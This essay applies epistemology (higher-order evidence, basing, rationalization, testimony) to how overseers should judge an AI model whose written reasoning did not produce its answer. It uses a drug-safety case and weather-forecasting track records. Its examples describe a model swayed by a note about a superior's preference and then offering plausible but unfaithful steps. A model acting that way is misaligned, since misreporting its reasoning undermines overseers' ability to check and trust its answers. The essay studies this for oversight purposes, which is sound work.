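In DiPaolo's version of the case, a pilot wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. A full tank lasts 20,000 miles, and hers is three-quarters full. Hawaii was 16,000 miles away when she set off, and she has flown 5,000. She correctly works out that she has fuel for 15,000 miles and needs only 11,000. Then air traffic control warns her that her oxygen has dropped, which has probably distorted her recent reasoning without her noticing.

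Philosophers call this warning *higher-order evidence* because it is about how well she is thinking, not about fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a similar pilot, who knows that people doing such calculations at her altitude get them right only half the time. Many philosophers think she should become much less confident in her answer, since heading out over the Pacific would be reckless.

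The warning looks like an undercutter because it weakens her justification without being evidence that she is short of fuel, but it doesn't fit the formula. Her four figures entail that she has enough fuel, so the probability that she does, given those figures, is 1. Adding the oxygen warning leaves that probability at 1, because a shortage of oxygen doesn't change what 15,000 minus 11,000 is.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of a volunteer who is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. The volunteer correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull, then learns that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people almost always get such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly clear-headed. Christensen thinks the volunteer should become less confident in the answer, even if they are among the 20% whom the drug doesn't affect.

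The volunteer can't rule out the drug's effect by insisting that the answer is plainly right, because affected volunteers would say the same with just as much conviction. Christensen concludes that the volunteer has to *bracket* the original reasons, setting them aside to some extent even though they are still good.

Ordinary undercutting doesn't require this. Christensen imagines a juror with overwhelming evidence that a man called Jocko committed a murder. If the juror learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits all the same evidence, the juror can weigh everything in full and will find that it no longer singles out Jocko. If the juror learns instead that someone has slipped them a drug that distorts such judgements, the evidence supports Jocko's guilt as strongly as before, but the juror can't rely on their own assessment of it.

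Two other differences support treating higher-order evidence as a separate kind of defeat. Higher-order evidence suggests that the belief was unreasonable from the start, whereas the visitor was reasonable to think the wall was red before hearing about the lamp. DiPaolo adds that higher-order defeat doesn't depend on what the person concluded. The lamp defeats the belief that the wall is red but not the belief that it is white. The oxygen warning would have given the pilot a reason to revise either conclusion, that she had enough fuel or that she didn't.

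Not everyone accepts that such evidence should change the pilot's mind about the fuel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no workable set of rules for belief can allow for this kind of defeat. On her view, the pilot should keep believing that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support it. Sophie Horowitz replies that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could check her conclusions against themselves, find a perfect record, and decide that thin air had never affected her. That would be absurd, which is a strong reason to think the warning should lower her confidence.

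Whether the warning is an undercutter also depends on whose ground is in question. Suppose an air traffic controller hears only that the pilot has calculated that she has enough fuel. The controller had thought the chances were even, and pilots normally get such sums right 99% of the time. (These values are invented.) The controller should now be 99% confident that she has enough. If the controller then learns that she is short of oxygen, and that pilots in her condition are right only half the time, the controller should go back to 50%. This fits the formula exactly, because the controller's ground was the pilot's conclusion and the warning shows that her conclusion is a poor guide.

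A second controller who has the four figures can do the subtraction and ignore the warning. The pilot has the figures too, but if Christensen is right, she can't give them their full weight while she doubts her own reasoning. Until someone else checks the subtraction, she is in much the same position as the first controller.

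## Beliefs held for reasons other than the ones given

The pilot in DiPaolo's example correctly worked out that she had enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Suppose she did the same subtraction but believed the result only because she had read in her horoscope that her journey would be safe. The four figures she used are still an excellent reason to think she has enough fuel, and she knows all four, but they aren't why she believes it. If she had read in her horoscope that her tank would be empty, she would have turned back.

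Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, distinguishes two kinds of justification. A claim has *propositional justification* for a person when it has enough support for that person, whether or not they believe it. A person has *doxastic justification* when they believe the claim and are justified in believing it. The figures give the pilot propositional justification, but most philosophers would say her belief isn't doxastically justified, because it rests on a horoscope.

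Listeners can go wrong in the same way. In one of Smith's examples, someone in a café overhears a student say that the Jaguars came back to beat the Titans. The listener reasons that if the Jaguars had won, the student would have said so. Since the student did say so, the listener concludes that the Jaguars won. This argument is invalid, and Smith holds that a belief formed in a wrong way isn't justified even if the speaker is trustworthy.

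The *basing relation* holds between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, though that alone doesn't justify it. They disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason.

### Three accounts of basing

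On the causal account, which is the most common, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produced the belief or now sustains it. But one belief can cause another without being a reason for it. Alvin Plantinga imagines someone who suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. The belief "I see Sylvia" helped to cause the belief "my leg hurts", but nobody would offer it as evidence about the leg.

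Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. To find them, he asks whether the belief would change if someone intervened on the reason and held the other causes fixed, which is close to what researchers do when they edit one step of a trace. One problem is that if Sally infers one thing from her evidence and then a second thing from the first, her final belief isn't, on this view, based on the evidence she started with. John Turri instead requires that the way the reason causes the belief display one of the person's habits of thought, such as a pattern of inference, and dropping a teacup doesn't display any such habit.

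Keith Lehrer offers a harder case for causal accounts. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he also committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards and concludes from them that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that shows this, and recognizes that it does. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could never have overcome the lawyer's wish to see the murderer of all eight victims caught. Only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thinks the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the belief comes solely from the cards.

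Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's verdict with a counterfactual account, on which a belief can also be based on a reason that *would* have caused it without the actual cause. Suppose the lawyer had never consulted the cards but still believed the client was innocent. Then the wish to see one culprit caught can't have been strong enough to block that belief, so the argument would have produced it.

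Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's account with the case of a student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates from it how long each swing takes. The student's belief about the swing is based on the belief about the length. Suppose the measurement hadn't produced the belief about the length, but the student had held both beliefs anyway. Tolliver argues that the belief about the swing would then have caused the belief about the length, since the calculation also works in reverse. Swain's account would therefore wrongly count the belief about the length as based on the belief about the swing.

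Tolliver's own account is roughly that a belief is based on a reason if the person thinks the reason is evidence for it. One problem for this account is someone like Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader says. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his belief that it is raining still comes from looking out of the window. Small children are also a problem, since they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea of evidence.

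Keith Korcz combines the causal account with the account based on beliefs about reasons, so that either kind of link can be enough for a belief to be based on a reason. To exclude Ezekiel's case, he requires that the person's opinion about the reason come from the reason and the belief themselves, not from a cult leader. Critics find the combination ad hoc.

If a model's answer is enough like a belief, these accounts classify the early-answer version of the drug case differently. On a causal account, the four steps can't have produced an answer the model had already fixed, though they might have helped to keep it fixed. On Swain's account, they are a basis for the answer if the model would have reached B from them without the early answer. An account based on the model's own view of its reasons would accept nearly any steps the model treats as good ones, which makes it far too lenient for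 an overseer. The causal account is the most useful to an overseer because it concerns what would have changed the answer.

### Rationalization

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) say that a person rationalizes when a factor with little bearing on the truth makes them favour a conclusion and then biases their search for reasons to support it. The person's resulting justification leaves out that factor.

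In their main example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and wants to keep it. She tells herself that a man who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that some of the papers he sold her last week were wet, and that nearly everyone keeps the money in such cases. If she had seen someone else receive the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong for that person to keep it.

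Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two tests for rationalization:

- If Dana's justifications had not been available, would she have stayed about as confident, with other justifications or none?
- If she hadn't wanted the money, would she have found those justifications too weak?

Answering yes to both questions suggests rationalization. The tests don't define it, because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes hits on reasons that would convince an impartial person. Overseers can run rough versions of both tests on a model. Deleting the steps of its trace is like taking away Dana's justifications, and deleting the note about the head of research is like taking away her wish for the money.

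Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion isn't enough to count as rationalization in this sense. Someone who reads that ice cream manufacturers have found that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to life has good grounds to assume the study is bad before looking for the flaw. Likewise, a model that settled on drug B by comparing serious side effects, and wrote its steps afterwards, would not be rationalizing as Schwitzgebel and Ellis use the word, though it would be in the broader sense that Emmons and colleagues use.

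Rationalization can be hard to see in a single argument. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment in which Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner asked people to assess college applicants. Some applicants had high admission-test scores and mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. When the applicant was Black, participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rate whichever of the two was weaker as more important. Either ranking is defensible, and only comparing the cases shows that something else was behind it. Step 4 of the drug trace, which says that mild complaints should count for less, could also be a rationalization.

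### What it costs, and whether reasons found later can be good

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that rationalization does several kinds of harm. It makes people more confident than their evidence warrants, even when they happen to be right. It also blocks useful criticism. When people give their real reasons, others can question the conclusion and, separately, whether the reasons are good enough. For example, someone with no view about the stock market can still point out that a stranger's prediction on television is a poor reason to expect it to rise. Refuting reasons that aren't the real ones achieves little, since the speaker will probably just look for others. For much the same reason, people who rationalize can't properly criticize themselves. Rationalization also breeds distrust, because people see it more readily in others than in themselves.

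In a blog post, Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a further way rationalization harms the hearer. When a reason persuades an informed person, that is some evidence that it should persuade you too. If a colleague says she believes something because of reason R, you might therefore take R more seriously. But if she is rationalizing, R isn't what persuaded her. You can still examine R, but you can no longer treat her belief as evidence that R is a good reason. An overseer who finds that the four steps didn't produce the model's conclusion loses the same kind of evidence.

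One reply is that an idea's origin doesn't matter if the idea holds up. In a famous story, a chemist saw the structure of benzene in a dream, which was no problem because he could defend it to his colleagues afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Ellis partly agree. They use *basis shifting* for cases in which a biased person later finds fully satisfactory grounds for a belief and comes to hold it because of them. They also think it is reasonable to look for an argument after reaching a conclusion if one has good reason to trust the intuition behind it.

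But they doubt that a community of rationalizers would reliably reject its bad arguments, at least in moral and philosophical reasoning, where quality is hard to judge. They are more optimistic about questions with straightforward formal solutions, which leave less room for bias. The reply therefore works much better for a sum that anyone can check than for a judgement like the one in step 4. Basis shifting also concerns the person who holds the belief. If the model never came to base its answer on the later reasons, those reasons can justify the overseer's belief only if the overseer can assess them.

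D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, takes the harsher view that rationalizers only pretend to inquire. In D'Cruz's example, a journal has rejected Fred's paper, and the reviewers listed its faults in painstaking detail. Fred decides that his work is too creative for them, that nobody could read all the literature, and that the reviewers are lazy or plan to steal his ideas. D'Cruz argues that Fred settled whether the paper was any good before he began, so he is aiming for a story that sounds plausible rather than trying and failing to find out.

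The evidence still constrains Fred a little. He can't claim that the reviewers rejected the paper because of its font, and he might fail to find any story good enough. But he has more freedom than someone trying to get things right, because he can use considerations that only look relevant or give real ones too much weight. D'Cruz compares him with Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, such as a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers to seem patriotic and doesn't care what the audience believes about history.

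D'Cruz disagrees with Schwitzgebel and Ellis about whether rationalizers must be sincere. Schwitzgebel and Ellis require that rationalizers accept their reasons at least weakly and for a time, while D'Cruz allows that they may know the reasons don't establish the conclusion. The hint experiments can't settle which description fits a model better, because they measure what changes its answers, not what it is trying to do. Either way, D'Cruz's account suggests that if a process selects arguments for sounding plausible, the fact that one sounds plausible is much weaker evidence that its conclusion is true.

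### Learning from a speaker with the wrong reasons, or none

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a primary-school teacher, Stella, who rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks teachers should teach what the scientific evidence supports. Stella therefore tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Stella can't know this herself, because she doesn't believe it, but Lackey argues that her pupils come to know it. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) summarizes Lackey's view as requiring that a speaker's statement be reliable, but not that the speaker know it is true.

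Other philosophers hold that testimony can only pass on what the speaker already has. Robert Audi thinks that a hearer can't gain knowledge from a speaker's word unless the speaker has that knowledge. Tyler Burge holds a related view about justification. As Smith describes it, the speaker's justification carries over to the hearer. But Stella has no justified belief about evolution to pass on. Defenders of such views can deny that her pupils know, or say that the knowledge comes from biologists and only passes through her.

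It seems strange to deny that the pupils have learned something, particularly since most teachers rely on textbooks for much of what they teach. But Lackey's verdict depends on why Stella says what she says, which is that she follows the evidence. A colleague who taught whatever the school board wanted might give the same lesson word for word, but would teach the opposite if the board changed its mind. The colleague's pupils would believe something true, but their teacher's word would be a poor reason to believe it.

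The chick-sexer, another stock character in epistemology, sorts newly hatched chicks by sex for hatcheries, which is hard for an untrained person. In the philosophers' version, an expert sorts the chicks reliably and says she goes by how they look, but she actually goes by their smell.

According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if a suitable process caused it, so the chick sexer's belief about which chicks are male is justified. *Strong access internalism*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, says that a reason can justify a person's belief only if the person is aware of the reason. On that view her belief is not justified and she does not know which chicks are male. Anyone who accepts that view and also agrees with Audi has to deny that a farmer can gain this knowledge from her word alone.

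But the farmer may not need to rely on her word alone. Suppose the farmer has records of 1,000 chicks she sorted, and 980 of them grew up to be the sex she said. These records support her next verdict whether she sorts by sight or smell. Even someone who denies that she knows the chick's sex can accept that the farmer knows it, by inference from the records. This seems right, and the same applies to the other-route version of the drug case if the overseer has records of how the model did on similar questions.

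The farmer still doesn't know how she sorts the chicks. If the farmer tries to sort them by the look she described, the results will be poor. More seriously, neither of them will know when to stop trusting her. A cold could ruin her sense of smell, and both would carry on as before because her eyesight was fine. A false account of a reliable method can therefore leave its current conclusions as accurate as ever while hiding the conditions under which the method would fail.

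### When an odd origin matters

The expert's hidden method at least responds to the chicks, but the hidden cause of a belief often has no connection to the belief's subject. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and truths that depend on how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

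Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as one that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same influence can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are correct, but it does bear on whether her belief about where she was born is true. Explaining why someone holds a belief also need not cast doubt on it. White, in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is part of the cause of the belief and is also good evidence for it.

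Every belief reflects some irrelevant influence, so if all such influences were damaging, no belief would be justified. At the other extreme, Ronald Dworkin thought that people who have good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this view would also let people ignore the discovery that someone had brainwashed them.

Others point out that the same evidence may sometimes permit more than one reasonable conclusion, so learning that one could have believed otherwise needn't be alarming. Vavova replies that an influence can still show that a person has broken their own standards, for example through wishful thinking. On Vavova's account, White instead holds that irrelevant influences give no reason for doubt by themselves, but only through other things, such as disagreement.

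Vavova's own proposal is the *Good Independent Reason Principle*: to the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something, they should revise their confidence in it as far as they can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the thinking that led to it. The principle applies only when people have reason to think they are mistaken, so merely lacking independent proof that they are right doesn't trigger it.

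Vavova mentions a person who learns that they were hypnotized to believe that Portland is the capital of Maine (it is Augusta). If they set that belief aside, they still know that hypnosis can make people believe things whether or not the things are true. That is a good independent reason to expect a mistake, so they should stop believing that Portland is the capital until they can check an atlas. They have this reason even if nobody disagrees with them, which counts against the idea that the problem always comes from disagreement.

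Cohen's case is less clear-cut. If he sets aside his view and his arguments for it, he is left with two groups of able philosophers who know the same arguments and disagree. One group must be wrong, and nothing about Oxford suggests that the Harvard group is. The principle seems to require him to be less confident. But White has a point, because this result depends mostly on the disagreement. If philosophers everywhere accepted the distinction and Cohen learned only that he had picked it up from his Oxford tutors, he would have no particular reason to think the tutors were wrong, and the principle would not require him to be less confident.

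The independence requirement also explains why the overseer in the note version can't dismiss the problem by rereading the four steps and finding them convincing. Those steps come from the process under suspicion. The overseer could instead ask what the head of research knows about the drugs, or have someone who hasn't seen the trace analyse the trial data.

Overseers are judging someone else's answer rather than their own belief, but people often apply similar reasoning to other speakers. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, discusses Hilary Putnam, who kept his political views despite disagreeing with his colleague Robert Nozick, partly because he thought non-rational forces had swayed Nozick. Discounting a speaker this way can be reasonable, but it is also convenient, because people see bias in others much more easily than in themselves. An overseer who looks for hidden influences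 only after an unwelcome answer will trust welcome ones too much.

### Is a model a witness or an instrument?

The farmer could treat the chick-sexer as a colleague whose word can be trusted, or as a device that sorts chicks. Philosophers have the same choice about conversational AI. If someone asks ChatGPT who the 39th US president was and believes the answer, "Jimmy Carter", this looks very much like believing a friend. But ChatGPT is a machine, and believing its output could be more like believing a thermometer reading.

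Iizuka thinks the classification should depend on how people take the output. They treat the AI as a testifier if they believe exactly what the output says, and as an instrument if they interpret the output and believe something else. People can also treat other people as instruments. Iizuka imagines an alien who speaks ordinary English but sees all colours reversed and so says that the sky is yellow. A researcher who knows this can learn from him that the sky is blue.

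An instrument can be wrong and still be useful in this way, but it must be *stable*, meaning that its output has a constant relation to how things are. The owner of a clock that is always ten minutes fast can work out the time by subtracting ten minutes, but couldn't do so if the clock were sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. The user also needs good reason to believe that the instrument is stable, and a reliable way of interpreting it.

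For people who take an AI at its word, Iizuka gives a formula that allows for their ability to filter out falsehoods. Let *a* be the share of the AI's statements that are true. Let *b* be the chance that the user judges a statement correctly, by believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then the chance that a statement the user believes is true is

*ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

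With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, the result is about 93%, so a good filter makes a mediocre source quite useful.

Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate. Bell presumes that current AIs lack such mental states, so their answers aren't literally testimony. Some philosophers respond by inventing concepts such as "AI-testimony", but Bell thinks this does little to answer the practical questions. Bell instead proposes reasoning about an AI *as if* it were a human testifier. This works when the two share the features relevant to the question, such as a track record, and no known difference between them undermines the comparison.

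Bell's main illustration is Amber Ross's work on when to rely on AI systems that nobody can explain. Laypeople often have to trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and Ross adapts the conditions for trusting them to AI. Two of her minimal conditions are that people can't satisfactorily explain the system in the time available and that more transparent systems can't in practice do the job.

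Neither Iizuka nor Bell discusses false explanations, but their views have consequences for them. To someone who reads a model as an instrument, the answer and the explanation are separate outputs, and a false explanation is like a wrong label next to an accurate dial. It does no harm as long as the answer keeps its stable relation to the facts. The note version is worrying on this view because the answer changed with a remark about someone's preference, so the instrument is less stable than it seemed. A false explanation could even be informative. If the late caveats that Turpin noticed in swayed models proved to be a regular pattern, an overseer could treat such a caveat as a sign that the model had been swayed, instead of believing it.

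A false explanation does more harm to someone who takes the answer at face value, because many people judge answers by whether the reasons make sense. If the reasons look equally sensible whether the answer is right or wrong, this test is no better than chance. In Iizuka's formula, *b* then falls to 0.5, and the chance that a believed statement is true drops from 93% to 60%, the same as for the AI's statements in general.

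Bell's approach requires choosing carefully which human to compare the model with. When a witness gives a false account of how they know something, we suspect them of lying and start to doubt the rest of what they say. But Bell lists sincerity among the human features that have no counterpart in AI, so that suspicion doesn't automatically apply to a model. Bell also says the approach probably doesn't suit questions that depend on a system's internal make-up, and whether an explanation matches the process behind an answer is such a question.

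Bell allows the human model to be adjusted to resemble the AI more closely. For the other-route version of the drug case, the chick-sexer is a much better comparison than a lying witness, because her verdicts are good and only her explanation of them is wrong. For the note version, a teacher who says whatever the school board wants is a closer match. In the early-answer version, the overseer doesn't yet know whether the model resembles the chick-sexer or the teacher.

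## Which of an overseer's reasons to believe the answer survive

An overseer who learns that the four steps did not produce the answer "B is safer" might reason as follows:

1. The overseer believes that B is safer because the steps support that conclusion and produced the model's answer.
2. The steps did not produce the answer.
3. Learning this removes the support that the steps gave.
4. The overseer has no other ground for believing that B is safer.

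So the overseer should suspend judgement about which drug is safer and go back to whatever they thought before the model answered, rather than conclude that A is safer.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept the conclusion, but the premises are less certain than they seem. Even the second, that the steps did not produce the answer, is rarely certain. An overseer who knows only that the model often writes unfaithful traces can only suspect this. In the note version, the note may have influenced the answer partly through step 4, in which case the steps did help produce it. That wouldn't give the overseer a reason to believe the answer, because the note would still have determined what the steps said.

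The bigger difficulty is the first premise, which combines two reasons for believing the answer and leaves out others. The overseer might have had any of these grounds, or a mixture:

- They followed the steps and found that the steps showed B to be safer.
- They took the steps as a report of how the model reached its answer, and thought that it was a good way to reach one.
- They relied on the model's record on questions like this one.
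- They took the quality of the steps as a sign that the model understands drug trials.

### Following the argument

*Rationality and Higher-order Awareness* (2022) describes a murder investigation in which Sherlock Holmes and Watson both come to believe that the butler is guilty. Holmes believes it because of the evidence they have found, but Watson believes it because the butler is Scottish and he is prejudiced against Scots. Suppose Watson writes up the case, listing all the evidence and leaving out his prejudice. A reader who works through the list and sees that it proves the butler's guilt has the same reasons as Holmes, even though the list came from Watson.

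An overseer who followed the model's argument is in a similar position. Discovering that the argument didn't produce the answer doesn't identify a bad step in it. *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification* (Melis 2016) gives an example of more damaging news: a logician tells someone that their apparent proof of a theorem contains a mistake. If the logician had said only that whoever wrote the proof guessed the theorem first, the proof would be as good as before.

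However, the overseer can check only part of the argument about the drugs. They can confirm step 3 with basic statistics, since a gap of sixty to thirty would arise in only about one trial in 800 if the drugs were equally safe. For the other steps, they rely on the model's report of a file they have not opened.

Even if all the facts are true, the model may have picked them to suit its answer. Suppose that the trial measured ten independent aspects of safety. If B is the safer drug, each measure has a 70% chance of favouring B, and if A is safer, each has a 30% chance. (These values are invented.) The overseer starts with even odds, then reads a trace that cites three measures, all favouring B. If the model chose the three without looking at which drug they favoured, the odds that B is safer are

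(0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, a 93% chance.

But suppose the model had already settled on B and searched for three measures that favoured it. It would find them in 99.8% of trials where B is safer, and also in 61.7% of trials where A is safer. The odds that B is safer are now only

0.998 ÷ 0.617 ≈ 1.6 to 1, a 62% chance.

The overseer has read the same three true facts in both cases, so this reason to believe the answer survives intact when the argument is complete in itself, like a proof. It is weaker when the argument depends on facts the model selected, unless the overseer looks at the rest of the data.

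### Trusting the trace as a report, or as a sign of competence

Another overseer may have relied less on the argument itself than on what it seemed to show about how the model reached its answer. This overseer would reason that the model had apparently compared serious side effects in two well-matched groups, which is a good way to answer the question, so its answer was probably right. The discovery that the model did not reach its answer that way removes this reason completely in every version of the case.

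McGrath gives a parallel from journalism. A reader believes a Buzzfeed report that an official persuaded someone to lie under oath, then learns that the reporters relied entirely on one anonymous source with personal interests at stake. The reader had assumed that the story came from ordinary reporting. Without that assumption, the story is a poor reason to believe the accusation, though the accusation may well be true.

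The stated steps may also have given the overseer reason to think the model knows the subject. A model that writes sensibly about matched groups and chance variation has learned something about drug trials, and it may have used that knowledge to reach its answer without writing down how. Discovering that the stated steps did not produce the answer weakens this reason to believe it, because the model can have the knowledge without using it.

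How much this weakens the overseer's reason to believe the answer depends on whether the model writes better steps for right answers than for wrong ones. The overseer in the note version can check by reading what the model wrote after they deleted the note, when it answered "A is safer" and presumably gave steps for that too. If those steps are just as sensible, sensible steps are no evidence of which answer is right.

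### A forecaster that gives no reasons

The fourth premise, that the overseer has no other reason to believe the answer, is false if the model has a good enough record. The US National Hurricane Center relies on Google DeepMind's weather model, which has a track record but gives no reasoning. The model takes in the current state of the atmosphere and produces possible paths and wind speeds for a storm up to fifteen days ahead. In the AFP report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, names it among the best-performing aids for forecasting a storm's path and strength.

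Forecasters can't explain the success of Google DeepMind's weather model. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the hurricane expert Michael Lowry says of such models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in the same report that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable. The developers don't fully understand the model's success either. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open research question how the model predicts so accurately from data about 100 times coarser than traditional models use.

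The record is convincing partly because of how the developers built it. Alet, Andersson and colleagues explain in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) that they used storms from 2022 to settle the design, froze it, and then tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. For each test year they trained it only on data from earlier years, so the answers couldn't have been in its training data. Its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system. The model then made public forecasts before anyone knew where the storms would go. By early September 2026, its five-day track forecasts for the season were up to 30% better than the center's official ones, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

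If someone attached a paragraph of invented meteorology to each of these forecasts, the paragraphs would be unfaithful, but the forecasts would be just as accurate as before, and a forecaster relying on the record would have no reason to stop. An overseer with a comparable record for a language model's answers on drug trials could likewise keep relying on it after learning about the four steps.

Few overseers have such a track record to rely on. A storm reaches land within days, so forecasters can soon score the model's forecasts, and a single season gives them many to score. If a model is asked which of two drugs is safer, it can take years to learn whether its answer was right. The center's forecasters also don't use the model on its own. Brown says individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones best capture a storm and blend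 them.

### When a record carries over to a new question

A model may have a good record on one kind of question and a poor one on another, even within a single forecast. DeepMind's model was the best at predicting the path of Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, but Meszaros reports that the center's blended forecast was better at predicting the storm's strength. According to WPLG Local 10, the European weather centre's AI model was very good at predicting storm paths in 2025 but worse at predicting their strength than simple historical averages would have been.

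Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar split when they identified storms in the weather maps produced by DeepMind's FGN model. FGN located about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025 more accurately than the leading physics-based system did. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based system estimated more accurately.

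An overseer also needs to know whether a system's track record applies to cases more extreme than any it has met. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with an older AI weather model, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version on all their data from 1979 to 2015 and another without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 (5 is the strongest). For a third version, they removed the same amount of data at random, to check that any difference was not just due to having less data.

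All these versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so an overseer who looked only at that record would have trusted them equally. But when the researchers tested them on twenty Category 5 storms, the version trained without strong cyclones failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Other versions were trained on strong cyclones from every ocean region except one. They did much better on Category 5 storms in the missing region, though usually not as well as the version trained on everything. Skill carried over between oceans, where the same physical processes drive the storms, but not from the powerful storms outside the tropics that remained in all the training data. Those storms have equally low air pressure at their centres, but different processes drive them.

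This suggests that the record for the drug question should consist of earlier questions that required the same kind of judgement. Questions that share only the topic of drug trials may be as misleading as storms that share only a low air pressure. If the model could answer most of them by comparing two counts, its success shows that it can compare sixty with thirty, but not that it can weigh serious side effects against the larger number of patients who stopped taking B.

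The number of earlier questions matters too. A model that is wrong 10% of the time would still get a perfect score on about one in 24 sets of thirty questions.

A model's track record is still a reason to believe its answer after we learn that its traces are often unfaithful, because the record already includes answers with unfaithful traces. If the model got 95 out of 100 similar questions right, learning that many of those traces were unfaithful doesn't change that figure. Learning that the trace for the current question is unfaithful could still matter. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers came with unfaithful traces, and four of the five mistakes were among them. The relevant record is then 16 out of 20, or 80%. Whether mistakes actually cluster like this would have to be measured.

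### How a direct answer can be reliable

A system's track record is easier to trust if one can see how the system might have earned it. In an essay written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current models, AI researcher Owain Evans offers an explanation, though he marks parts of it as speculative. When someone asks GPT-3.5 whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false, it immediately answers "No". Evans is confident that it has not evaluated the proof first, and most people who know that the theorem is true haven't gone through the proof either. The answer comes from the human texts that the model learned from, and any justification the model gives afterwards did not cause it.

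In the simplified picture in Evans's essay, a model retrieves many relevant traces of its training text and combines them, rather than merely repeating one person's answer. Training for accuracy has led it to favour text that resembles reliable sources. Evans compares the result, which is something like a weighted vote, with prediction markets and averaged forecasts, which often do better than most of their individual contributors.

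If 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Evans notes the same problem with models, which do badly where nearly all human answers are poor. Real sources also copy from each other, so even when each is usually right, their majority is less reliable than these figures suggest.

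The voting picture leaves out what models can work out silently. Evans acknowledged that models can answer elementary mathematics questions they have never seen, which no vote among memorized answers could explain, but he thought this ability was quite limited. GPT-4, for example, had trouble saying which of two famous people was born first if their birth years were close. In the later preeclampsia case, Claude silently inferred the patient's condition, which shows that a model's direct answer can also depend on reasoning about the details it is given.

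The model could have reached a reliable early answer about drug B in at least two ways. If doctors have used both drugs for years, it could have drawn on what people have written about them. If the drugs are new, little has been written about them, so the model must have used the trial data if its answer was better than a guess.

The difference matters even if both routes usually give right answers. An overseer who asks about a trial probably wants to know what it adds to existing knowledge. If the model's answer came from the published literature, it adds nothing to that literature, and an overseer who had already read the literature and then treated the answer as evidence from the trial would be counting the same studies twice.

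### Three versions, three verdicts

The discovery that the steps did not produce the answer affects the four grounds differently in each version of the case.

| The overseer's ground | Note version | Early-answer version | Other-route version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the steps | Weakened, since the model may have chosen facts to suit the note | Weakened if the model chose facts to suit its answer | Weakened if the model chose facts to suit its answer |
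| Took the steps as a report of a good process | Removed | Removed | Removed, but another good process takes its place |
| Relied on the record | Doesn't support "B" unless the record covers prompts with such notes | Left alone if the record covers this kind of question | Left alone |
| Took the steps as a sign of competence | Almost worthless if the steps for A are as good | Weakened | Weakened |

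In the note version, the overseer should stop believing that B is safer, and may have reason to believe that A is safer instead. The overseer knows that the model answers "A is safer" when the note is missing. If the model has a good record on prompts without such notes, that record supports A. The overseer would then have a rebutting defeater as well as an undercutting one.

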